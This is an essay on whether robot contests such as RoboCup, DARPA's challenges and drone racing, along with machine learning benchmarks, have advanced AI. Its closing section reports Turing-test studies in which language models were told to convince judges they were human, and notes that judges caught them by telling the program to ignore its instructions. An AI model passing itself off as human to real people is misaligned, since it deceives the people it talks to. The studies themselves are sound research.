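Martin Riedmiller's research group built a middle-size team, Brainstormers Tribots, because it wanted a robot for reinforcement learning experiments. The robot first needed vision, a model of its surroundings and reliable software, so the group could not start the experiments for three years. The team became world champion in 2006 and 2007. Lauer and Riedmiller looked back on six years of this work in *Participating in Autonomous Robot Competitions*.

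Lauer and Riedmiller admitted that many of their team's developments remained unpublished because the members had concentrated on tournaments. Reviewers often rejected papers about robot soccer for lacking theory. In 2005 the team skipped the world championship to leave time for other research. Money was also a problem. Attending two tournaments in 2007 cost €30,000, and spare parts, batteries and other supplies cost at least another €10,000, although the team built no new robots that year. Lauer and Riedmiller suggested holding the world championship only every other year.

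But the group also did research it might never have started without soccer. It developed new ways for a robot to work out its position and follow a moving ball. It then applied learning methods from the soccer robots to steering a real car and scheduling jobs. Whether soccer pulled the group off course depends on whether three more years of learning experiments would have been worth more than the research on vision.

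### Fast fruit flies

Chess is the main precedent for the critics' worry. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila, or fruit fly, of AI. Geneticists study fruit flies because they can keep a thousand in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks. Chess was supposed to give AI researchers a similarly simple and convenient way to learn about intelligence in general.

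John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought chess researchers had neglected this aim. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, he wrote in *Science* that it was as if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned something, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explained how competing to win came to dominate computer chess research. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to play chess. It could examine all lines of play to a certain depth, or follow only the promising ones, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred the selective approach but worked out only the brute-force one in detail.

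Brute-force programs use a method called minimax. The program scores each final position, with high scores good for White and low scores good for Black. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, Black can reach a position worth −5 or one worth 3. After B, Black can reach 0 or 1. Black would choose −5 after A and 0 after B, so White should play B, even though A could lead to the highest score.

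A refinement called alpha–beta pruning reduces the search. If the program examines B first, it finds that White can get at least 0. As soon as it finds the −5 after A, it can reject A without examining Black's other reply. This matters because a typical position has about 38 legal moves, so one move by each side gives 38 × 38 = 1,444 possibilities, and two moves by each side give about 2 million.

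Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and it played better on every faster computer. Steady progress in tournaments also helped AI researchers in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to funding cuts. After the minimax program Chess 4.0 won an early computer chess championship, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second. IBM took it apart after the match and never explained its workings to researchers' satisfaction.

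Ensmenger concluded that tournaments had distracted researchers from more general methods and that computer chess had produced little theory. His history shows clearly why brute force won at chess, but it's weaker evidence that chess held back the rest of AI, because he didn't measure how many researchers would otherwise have done more useful work.

Later events also make games look more useful for AI research than they did in 2011. Ensmenger noted that some researchers had hopes for Go, which has too many possible moves for brute force. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, a victory the Computer History Museum uses to illustrate the rise of deep learning. AlphaGo combined neural networks with searching ahead, and its successor AlphaZero taught itself chess as well as Go. Searching ahead therefore proved useful beyond chess tournaments, but only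 after researchers added the kind of learning that those tournaments had done little to encourage.

### Do changing rules protect soccer?

The rules of chess stayed much the same while computers got faster, so one method could dominate for decades. But RoboCup's organisers can change the rules to remove a shortcut. Most middle-size teams used laser scanners to find the walls around the pitch until the league took the walls away in 2002 and 2003. The teams then had to develop cameras and software that could find the white lines.

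Opponents also change the problem. Lauer and Riedmiller recalled that in 2002 one middle-size team built a much stronger kicker and beat almost everyone. Other teams responded with better defending and faster vision, and attackers then learned to dribble past defenders and chip the ball over them. A single camera had trouble locating a ball in the air, so Riedmiller's team combined two to judge its position in three dimensions. The kicker, a special-purpose device of the kind that worried Anderson and colleagues, had led to new research on vision a few years later.

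Passing is a better example for the critics. RoboCup's supporters had promised teamwork from the start, and people had predicted for years that passing would become important. Some middle-size teams could pass by 2009, but passing still played no major part in tournaments because accurate chip kicks and fast dribbling gave a bigger advantage.

Changing the rules also helps only if the people who write them are willing to change them. Anderson and colleagues worried about teams' influence on the rules, but *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) presents it as a strength. Participants in each league elect a committee, which chooses rules that fit promising research, including work its members expect to get funded. The members know best what is nearly possible, but they are unlikely to choose rules that make their own projects useless.

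Besides self-interest, doubts about feasibility can make organisers cautious. In *Negotiating the Real World of Domestic Service Robotics*, Hauser, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied the organisers of RoboCup's household league by reading online discussions and meeting notes from 2015 to 2023 and visiting the annual competition. Organisers often agreed that a proposal would make the contest more realistic, natural or fair, but were much less likely to adopt it if it seemed infeasible. In these cases, replacing the committee with neutral outsiders might not have changed much.

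There seems to be less research of this kind on soccer teams. *Teaching Robots to Play Soccer* outlines Gupper's plan to join a humanoid team as both an ethnographer and a programmer for a doctoral project. Gupper wanted to show how people develop the robots' software, because stories about unstoppable AI hide the choices developers make. The project would help explain why a team prefers one solution to another, but it wouldn't measure whether the contest had changed the direction of research.

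### Four remedies

According to *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024), a paper on a contest for remotely operated robots, organisers must set tasks that leave the solution open. They have tried several ways to do this while preventing teams from winning with a narrow trick.

#### Many events for one robot

FIRA's HuroCup, which adds up one robot's scores over several events, seems to have discouraged special-purpose parts. Teams rarely fitted special throwing motors for the basketball event, for instance, because the extra weight would have hurt their scores in running and weightlifting. The weightlifting event also required the robot to walk 30 cm with the weight held low and another 30 cm with it overhead, which tested its balance more than its shoulder strength.

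HuroCup's organisers discouraged one shortcut by changing the obstacle run. In 2004 about half the teams used infrared distance sensors in the event, so the organisers added holes and gates, which such sensors can't easily detect. Fewer teams then used the sensors, and few complained when the organisers finally banned them for 2009. The rules also left colours and measurements deliberately loose. One of the Manitoba researchers remembered having to repaint lines at 2 a.m. during RoboCup 1999 because a team said its vision system couldn't cope with an extra 2 mm of width.

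Adding up scores doesn't guarantee an all-round robot, however. Suppose that eight events are worth up to ten points each:

| Robot | Three events | Other five events | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 each | 3 each | 45 | 243,000 |
| All-rounder | 5 each | 5 each | 40 | 390,625 |

The specialist wins if the organisers add the scores, but the all-rounder wins if they multiply them, because a low score then reduces the final result more. A drawback of multiplying is that a single zero would make the final result zero.

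The evidence that HuroCup produced more versatile robots comes mostly from its own organisers. Heise agreed that FIRA often set humanoids harder tasks than RoboCup did, but added that FIRA's tournaments were much smaller and mostly could not match RoboCup's technical level.

#### Surprise and technical challenges

RoboCup's organisers have used surprises to stop teams from preparing for one exact situation. They placed the ball at random in 2000 and secretly slowed down simulated players in 2001. In a related approach, the *2026.1* rule changes for RoboCup@Home, the household league, add a language model that rephrases the commands robots must carry out in one task, which should make it harder to tune a robot to fixed wording.

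Technical challenges also give teams a reason to work on skills that don't yet win matches. In 2009 humanoids had to take a throw-in. One robot threw the ball with a three-fingered gripper, but another that used both arms was steadier and threw it further. Middle-size teams could also present any research they liked, and in 2007 their entries included learning to dribble and recognising a referee's gestures. Lauer and Riedmiller found some of this work impressive but said people outside the league didn't see it. Nobody published a list of the topics, so teams put little effort into their entries.

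#### Shared code

Sharing code reduces duplicated work and lets newcomers spend more time on new ideas. heise reported that RoboCup teams made their programs and construction plans available after the tournament. But Lauer and Riedmiller, whose team competed in the middle-size league, wrote in the same year that the practice was not yet common there. Their team had published its code in 2005, and another had followed in 2006.

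In the small-size league, teams build and program their own robots, but since 2010 the league has provided a shared overhead camera system, according to Robohub's *An interview with Nicolai Ommer*. A team therefore can't win by having better cameras, but it also has no reason to improve the camera system for a match.

#### Identical robots

If every team has the same robot, no team can win by having a stronger kicker. *Robot Soccer Kit* (2025) goes further and suggests that organisers supply the robots and that teams swap them at half-time. Swapping the kit's small wheeled robots only requires moving the markers that an overhead camera uses to identify them. The idea would be much harder to apply to humanoids, because a team may have tuned its walking software to the worn joints of particular robots.

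RoboCup seems to be moving away from requiring identical robots. The Standard Platform League disappeared in the 2026 merger, and the household league has also ended its separate standard-platform class. Yet many humanoid teams have chosen the same manufacturer without being required to.

### One supplier for 38 teams

Five teams used Booster Robotics' robots in 2025, and 38 did in 2026. In *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (Jiang, 2026), the company said that teams in earlier years had to build their robots from scratch, in effect redoing work that had already been done. It said leading teams could now concentrate on perception, quick decisions and teamwork.

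Several other reports gave the same explanation, some in almost the same words. Liu and Wei used the phrase about reinventing the wheel as their own description of the contest. Robots and Startups' *Who won the Robot World Cup?* (2026) repeated much of the account and referred readers to Booster for more. The Next Web also described a shift from building robots to making them smarter, but noted that Booster wants to own the platform everyone else builds on. These reports are therefore not independent evidence that research has improved.

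Booster's account is also misleading about the past. Teams in the Standard Platform League had for many years bought their robots, first AIBOs and later NAOs, instead of building them. B-Human moved from the NAO to the Booster K1. Laue, a team member, expected that they would have to redevelop many software components for the new robot. Some of the increase from five to 38 therefore came from teams that replaced one bought robot with another, without giving up any mechanical research.

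Other teams did give up their own designs. Rhoban, from Bordeaux, had won KidSize titles with robots it designed itself, but in 2026 it came third in the Middle Division, where every team used the same robot. Some teams still build their own, and HERoEHS won the new league's award for the best customised humanoid with the fourth version of its robot ALICE.

Software research benefits when teams use the same robot. B-Human's opponents in Incheon had the same robot as it did, so its large wins are good evidence that its software was better. If the robots had been different, a stronger motor could have explained the same scores.

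The loss is harder to see because it may take years to appear. If few teams build robots, the better robot bodies needed for the 2050 goal will have to come from manufacturers, which also have to serve customers outside robot soccer. A company with thousands of robots to sell may well develop better bodies faster than students could, but it is less likely to publish its methods.

Depending on one supplier also gives that supplier influence over the contest. The American roadmap lists companies' role in proposing new RoboCup leagues as a strength. But a company that proposes a contest for its own robots has the same kind of stake in the rules as a team with an expensive kicker. Booster's chief scientist has also led the winning Tsinghua team. There is no evidence that this gave Tsinghua an unfair advantage, but organisers could prevent suspicion by requiring Booster to release updates and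 spare parts to all teams at the same time.

### Benchmarks without bodies

Machine learning researchers have argued in similar terms about their own benchmarks, most of which are fixed collections of questions, pictures or other data. In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that no limited set of tasks can measure general ability, and objected that the field treated a few benchmarks, such as the picture collection ImageNet, as if they did. The same year, Bernard Koch and colleagues found that researchers were concentrating on fewer data sets, and that data sets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

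In 2024, Koch and David Peterson described a longer history that resembles Ensmenger's account of chess. From the late 1980s, American government funders promoted benchmarks as a way to measure progress. Koch and Peterson argued that this helped AI recover from a loss of funding and prepared the way for deep learning, but also discouraged researchers from exploring anything else.

Competing on a benchmark can still produce real progress. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet by following the original procedure. Programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, but the programs that did best on the old pictures generally still did best.

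Some distortions are easier to produce with software than with robots. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a language model on a popular leaderboard before a release. If 27 equally good versions differed in score only by luck, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. A soccer team can't enter 27 times and keep the best result, and it can't memorise the answers because its opponents choose what to do next.

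Non-physical contests have spectacle and vested interests too. Chess programmers staged matches for publicity, and companies advertise their places on leaderboards. In a physical contest, teams can also gain an advantage from materials and machinery, such as a better rubber or a larger foot, without learning anything about intelligence. Engineers may value such improvements for their own sake, so the improvements are a distortion mainly when a contest is supposed to measure AI.

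Robots also break, and researchers have to repair and transport them. *Simulation leagues* (2014) describes these costs as a barrier that institutions with little funding can't overcome. Training a large language model costs far more than a team of soccer robots, but a small group can at least download someone else's model and test it cheaply. It can't do that with a robot, and a tournament on another continent adds airfares and freight every year.

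## What did other physical contests do for their fields?

Some robot contests have offered large cash prizes, which can help cover the cost of building machines. Several of them also had a fixed end and a sponsor that wanted to use the results, so their effects are easier to trace than RoboCup's.

### Driverless cars

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran three races for driverless vehicles. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. In the first two races, DARPA gave teams the route as a list of GPS positions shortly before the start, and the vehicles had to avoid rocks and ditches without human help. In the third, they had to merge into traffic and obey traffic rules. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s Grand Challenges*, reviews the results, which improved quickly:

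| Year | Course | First prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 229 km of desert | $1 million, unclaimed | Nobody finished; the best vehicle went about 12 km |
| 2005 | 212 km of desert | $2 million | Five finished; Stanford University won |
| 2007 | 97 km of streets with traffic | $2 million | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon University won |

Many of the people who built these vehicles went on to develop commercial ones. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team. Google's project became the company Waymo in 2016. In 2017, ten years after the last race, Waymo was testing cars on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in 2020. Urmson left to co-found Aurora, which develops driverless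 lorries. Bryan Salesky, another member of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen had invested billions of dollars in it.

This is a clearer path into industry than any from RoboCup. But research on driverless cars didn't start with DARPA. Mani points out that NavLab 5, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle, had crossed the United States in the 1990s, though people worked its pedals. The races probably saved Google time, because it could hire engineers who had already made complete vehicles work.

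The military gained less from the races and fell far short of the 2015 target. Civilian progress was also slower than many had hoped. In 2021 Mani judged that researchers were a little more than halfway to a car that avoids accidents, and no manufacturer had yet tried to mass-produce a car that could drive itself everywhere.

### Falling humanoids

The Fukushima accident prompted DARPA to try the same approach with disaster robots. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals near Los Angeles in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to complete eight tasks with a robot. The robot had to drive a car, climb out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, perform a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. People could help control the robots remotely, but DARPA restricted the radio link. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won $2 million by completing all eight tasks in under 45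 minutes.

Operators did more on some teams than on others. According to The Robot Report, the second-placed team's operator took over when the robot seemed stuck, while the fourth-placed team had nine people controlling its robot during different tasks.

The robots' falls got most of the attention, and a compilation video by the magazine IEEE Spectrum had 1.4 million views in a month. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* called for another contest. *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge* replied that the robots had improved greatly since the trials in December 2013, when they had tethers to catch them and depended much more on their operators.

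In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong. They looked for evidence that robots had fallen because they moved too fast, and found none. Hurrying affected the operators instead. Each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task or a long delay.

Small differences from practice also caused trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A Japanese robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell. Three teams had software bugs that they had missed despite extensive testing on copies of the course. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. None of the robots held the stair rail, although Atkeson and colleagues noted that even drunk people use nearby supports.

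These explanations come from voluntary reports, and Atkeson's team was one of the few whose robot did not fall, so its members had a reason to favour caution. But they also admitted that their robot finished its first run with only about 30 seconds to spare, and that they had skipped most of the tasks in rehearsal because they feared a fall would wreck it.

Atkeson and colleagues thought that improving how people operate robots would bring the most benefit for the money. They also noted that self-driving car companies were hiring any student with skills in perception and autonomy. DARPA's earlier contests may therefore have made it harder to find people for this one.

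DARPA didn't repeat the contest, although Atkeson and colleagues expected dramatic improvements if it did. Ten years later, humanoids were still not standard equipment for rescue crews. But some participants moved into industry. Jerry Pratt, who helped lead the second-placed team, became chief technology officer of the humanoid company Figure in 2022. Samsung became the largest shareholder in Rainbow Robotics, which researchers from KAIST's humanoid laboratory had founded before the contest.

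### Picking items for Amazon

The robots Amazon got when it bought Kiva could bring shelves to workers, but people still had to take the items off the shelves. In 2015 Amazon held the first Amazon Picking Challenge at a robotics conference in Seattle. Kiva's co-founder Peter Wurman was one of the organisers. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest.

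A robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 items from a Kiva shelf without human control, one from each of the shelf's 12 bins. The organisers had announced the 25 possible products in advance, including a spark plug, a packet of biscuits and a wire-mesh pencil cup that most sensors could hardly detect. An item was worth 10 points if it was alone in its bin (three bins), 15 if it shared the bin with one other item (six bins), and 20 if it shared the bin with two or more (three bins). A perfect run scored 180 points, plus 10 in bonuses for awkward items. Removing a wrong item carried a 12-point penalty.

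The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one and scored 148. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) picked seven. The other 24 teams made 19 correct picks combined, and about half of all teams scored nothing.

A survey after the contest suggested that suction worked better than fingers. Of the nine teams that used at least some suction, eight scored points, compared with five of the 16 that relied on gripping alone. Correll and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few picks. The teams that chose suction may also have been better in other ways.

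The 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge took place alongside RoboCup in Leipzig. The average picking score of the ten best teams rose by 38 per cent from the year before, even though the bins were more cluttered, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The winning robot picked nine of its 12 items. Some of the other leading teams gained points by placing the collecting box under the shelf and using a board as a ramp, so that dropped items slid into the box. Critics of robot soccer complain about this kind of trick, but a ramp might also be useful in a warehouse.

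Amazon ended the series after 2017. In 2022 it presented Sparrow, a robot arm that picks up individual products with suction cups. It is unclear how much the contest contributed to Sparrow. The contest had shown Amazon which methods worked and who was good at them, but Amazon also had its own engineers, and machine vision had improved enormously by then.

### Racing drones

Human drone racers wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and steer it by radio through a series of gates. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, give the top speeds of autonomous drones in earlier contests and experiments:

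| Year | Event | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Academic contest, Daejeon | 0.6 m/s |
| 2017 | Academic contest, Vancouver | 0.7 m/s |
| 2018 | Academic contest, Madrid | 2.0 m/s |
| 2019 | Academic contest, Macau | 2.5 m/s |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot | 9.2 m/s |
| 2022 | Swift, in a laboratory | About 22 m/s |
| 2025 | Abu Dhabi | About 28 m/s |

The drones' speed rose most sharply in 2019, when the defence company Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League offered a $1 million prize. They also gave every team the same hardware, so the prize may not fully explain the increase. The next large rise came without a public contest, from the University of Zurich's Swift, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2023. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on an indoor track, and the researchers had used motion-capture cameras to train part of the system.

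The April 2025 contest in Abu Dhabi did not allow such help. Each autonomous drone had one camera and motion sensors, and teams could not use outside tracking or measure the course precisely. The drones flew two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 m wide. The total prize money was $1 million.

A drone from Delft University of Technology won the time trial and then beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents recorded no time. The fastest human time in the tournament's published results was 19.14 seconds. Neither side has a recorded time in the final, so that win is weaker evidence of speed than the earlier two. Two other autonomous drones were eliminated in the quarter-finals without finishing, which suggests that Delft's team was well ahead of the other autonomous teams.

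Delft's researchers trained the drone's control program by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They used domain randomisation, often varying properties such as motor strength by 40 or 50 per cent. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it didn't reproduce the vision system's errors.

Newer contests use similar rules. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes an American contest that attracted thousands of teams, which all flew the same drone with a single camera and no GPS.

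### Table tennis

Ace, a robot arm on a moving base built by Sony AI, plays table tennis under the sport's official rules. Its results against people have improved within a year:

| Date | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | Won three of five matches |
| April 2025 | Two professionals | Lost both matches |
| December 2025 | Two elite players and two professionals | Beat both elite players and one professional |
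| February to April 2026 | Eight professionals | Beat seven of them at least once |

Elite players here have more than ten years' experience and train for about 20 hours a week, according to heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. Sony AI (2026) reported the 2025 matches when *Nature* published the research. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports the 2026 results, which include wins over Miyuu Kihara, who was 26th in the women's world ranking, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five.

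"Seven of eight" slightly overstates Ace's dominance. It won only one of three matches against one of the men and half of its matches against another. Ono, the man who beat it every time, had never ranked above 296th. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, who could get past its defence with more power or better serves.

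Almost every opponent was unfamiliar with Ace. Hirano found it hard to play against a machine that showed no sign of frustration or confidence. Professionals who could study it for months might find more weaknesses.

Sony AI improved Ace mainly by retraining it. The company added shots from matches against strong players to the simulator, corrected the simulated physics of the ball and used larger neural networks. It also fitted stronger motors and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Ace still uses nine fixed cameras and three spin-measuring devices, all placed around the court.

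No contest led to Ace, because Sony AI arranged the matches itself. Humanoids had their first table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, where a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that the runners-up, from the University of Hong Kong, had started their project months before they knew about the event. The contest therefore gave them an occasion to show work they had already begun. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that their robots relied on ten external cameras around the table to track the ball.

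### Why soccer is harder

Machines have beaten good human players in drone racing and table tennis but are nowhere near doing so in soccer. The tasks differ in several ways:

| | Drone race | Table tennis | Soccer under the 2050 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines per side | One | One | Eleven |
| Length | About 17 seconds for Delft's drone | Three games at most in Ace's matches | 90 minutes |
| Physical contact | None intended | None | Frequent |
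| Body | A drone | Any shape | Human shape |
| Cameras | On the drone | Around the table | On each robot |

Short contests favour machines that are fast but unreliable. Delft's most reliable program completed 88.4 per cent of its 43 flights, at about 23 seconds each. If every flight had the same independent chance of success, the drone would complete ten in a row about 29 per cent of the time (0.884¹⁰). A 90-minute soccer match lasts as long as about 235 such flights. A soccer robot therefore has far more time to make mistakes, although it can get up after many of them, which a crashed drone can't.

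Having only one machine per side also helps. In Abu Dhabi, Delft's drone came third in a race between four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid collisions. *On Your Own* (2025) lists races that mix several human and robot vehicles as an open problem. A soccer player has to deal with 21 others and can't keep away from them.

Simulation is easier when players don't touch each other. A table tennis simulator has to model the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket, and Sony AI could correct the model with measurements from real matches. A soccer simulator would also have to model what happens when a defender leans on an attacker who is turning on wet grass. Real matches against professionals could supply that data, but few would risk being injured by a heavy robot that is still learning to tackle.

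These differences don't explain everything. A racing car is also a single machine that tries to avoid contact, yet driverless racing cars are still slower than professional drivers. In 2024 the best driverless cars in Abu Dhabi were ten seconds slower than the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat, according to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026). Maher (2026) reports in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that they were within a few seconds of human pace by September 2026. One likely reason the cars still lag is that engineers can crash many small drones while testing, but not many racing cars.

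### Research on innovation prizes

In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for highly efficient cars. Using observation, interviews and surveys, they compared the contest's objectives, design and performance with what economic theory and policy documents would lead one to expect. They found that both had paid too little attention to how hard it is to write the rules and run the contest, and that views of what motivates entrants also needed revising.

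This method gives a detailed picture of one prize, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show what carmakers and inventors would have done without the $10 million. The foundation behind the prize gave permission for the study and, according to MIT News, had been running a laboratory at Murray's university since 2007, so the researchers were not complete outsiders. None of the winning cars went into mass production.

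The Ansari X Prize, for a privately built crewed spacecraft, is the usual example of how much spending a contest can attract. Burt Rutan's team won the $10 million prize in 2004. The teams reportedly spent more than $100 million in total, including over $20 million from the winner's backer, Paul Allen. Supporters see this as a bargain for the sponsor, but the cost to society was the full $100 million, some of which paid for several teams to solve the same problems separately.

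The best evidence on whether prizes influence what people invent comes from farming. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of prizes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, beginning in 1839. For part of that time, the society used a fixed rotation to decide which kinds of machine could win, so it wasn't simply choosing technologies that were already improving. Prizes attracted more entries and led to more patents for the chosen kinds of machine. Medals had a stronger effect than money, which fits RoboCup, where teams work for months without a large cash prize.

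How organisers divide the prize money may matter less than one would expect. In an experiment, Graff Zivin and a colleague found that giving everything to the winner did not reduce participants' output on average and increased it when they worked in teams. The experiment compared two kinds of prize, so it doesn't show how a prize compares with a research grant.

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a general review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found little quantitative evidence about the effects of large prizes. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes and so has an interest in showing that they work, also acknowledges that causal evidence is only emerging. One reason it gives is that organisers tailor each prize to a particular problem, which makes prizes hard to compare.

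### Which features went with lasting effects?

A comparison of five contests gives some hints about design:

| Contest | First prize | Possible buyer | What followed in about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA driving | $2 million | US military | Driverless cars from companies that hired participants |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | $2 million | Disaster services | Little use in disasters; some participants joined humanoid companies |
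| Amazon Picking Challenge | $20,000 in 2015 | Amazon | Picking robots at Amazon, with an unclear link to the contest |
| Automotive X Prize | $5 million | Car buyers | No mass-produced winner |
| RoboCup soccer | No large cash prize | None for soccer robots | Kiva hired participants; a few other spillovers |

Prize money alone doesn't explain the differences between the contests. DARPA offered the same first prize for its humanoid contest as for its later driving contests, and the X Prize paid the most but didn't produce the car with the most influence on industry. A fixed end date doesn't explain the differences either, because all the contests with large prizes had one. A deadline may still help by forcing teams to finish a working machine, as D'Andrea found with RoboCup's yearly deadline.

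It is also unclear whether the teams have to be professional. In the driving contests, Volkswagen helped Stanford and General Motors helped Carnegie Mellon, but the universities led both teams. A team of seven graduate students and an undergraduate won Amazon's first contest, while a team with three professional engineers came third with far fewer points.

Closeness to a real use looks more important, since companies already pay people to drive and pick items. But the X Prize cars were also close to a real use, and a working disaster robot would be valuable. The driving contests also had the advantage that DARPA ran them three times, so teams could learn from failure. Their engineers could put sensors and software into ordinary cars that already worked, while the humanoid teams also had to make the robot's body reliable.

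A contest result can become a product quickly if a buyer is already waiting. *Robot competitions, challenges and awards* (Robohub, 2012) notes that the Rainhill Trials of 1829 offered steam-engine builders business contracts as well as prize money. After winning, Robert Stephenson's company supplied more locomotives to the railway that had held the trials. A modern example is the Pentagon's Gauntlet, a contest for small military drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers. Such contests reward companies that can deliver soon, so they may do little for research that needs 20 years. In the driving contests, the most important buyer was Google, which hadn't sponsored them and mostly wanted to hire the people involved.

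Five contests are far too few to separate these explanations. The features listed above are prize money, an end date, professional teams, closeness to practical use and a buyer. If each is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and most have no example.

A pattern can also easily appear by luck. Suppose three of six contests succeeded, and a feature with no effect was present in three of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three contests from six, so the feature would match the successes perfectly 5 per cent of the time. With five such features, at least one would match perfectly about 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

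The choice of cases makes the problem worse, because people remember contests that produced an industry or a striking failure. Most fall somewhere in between. In the summer of 2026, for example, teams in Alaska competed for $11 million in a contest to detect and fight wildfires with autonomous machines. Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that nobody won the grand prize, although the defence company Anduril received $2.2 million. The contest's lasting effects, if any, may not be clear until the 2030s. A fairer test of contest design would cover every large robot contest from a given period, including the forgotten ones, and follow each for the same number of years.

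## Did AI advance through physical tasks or through text?

When Cohen criticised the Turing test in 2004, no machine came close to passing it. About 20 years later, large language models passed. These are neural networks trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Their success is a good test of the claim that AI needed a goal like soccer.

### Judges who preferred the machine

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a controlled version of Turing's game. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 people from a website that pays research participants. They took turns as judge and as the human contestant, playing 1,023 games in all.

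The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. In the basic instructions, they told a model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. In the persona instructions, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

| Program | Instructions | Share of games in which judges took it for the human |
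|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

Judges mistook GPT-4.5 with a persona for the real person in 185 of 254 games, or 73 per cent. If they had guessed, that share would have fallen between 44 and 56 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so they did worse than guessing.

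Hayes and Ford had objected that a machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, which might only mean that the judge was careless. Judges identified the human in 77 per cent of the games against ELIZA, so most could recognise a poor imitation, which partly answers the objection.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of the study, added 396 games that lasted 15 minutes instead of five. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa in 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for ELIZA. The researchers suggested testing conversations of an hour or more and using judges who are experts in AI or psychology.

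An earlier online game, described in *Who are you?* (2026), favoured the machines less clearly. Over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players identified it correctly in 60 per cent of games, only a little better than guessing.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail to pass as human in Finnish, because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They let the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own persona instructions. In 36 games, judges identified the human correctly 17 times, chose wrongly 16 times, and were undecided three times. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, the result could still be consistent with judges like these identifying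 the human about two-thirds of the time.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but Jones and Bergen found that judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games and made small talk in 61 per cent. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the program to ignore its instructions. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a respondent was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the Turing test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is.

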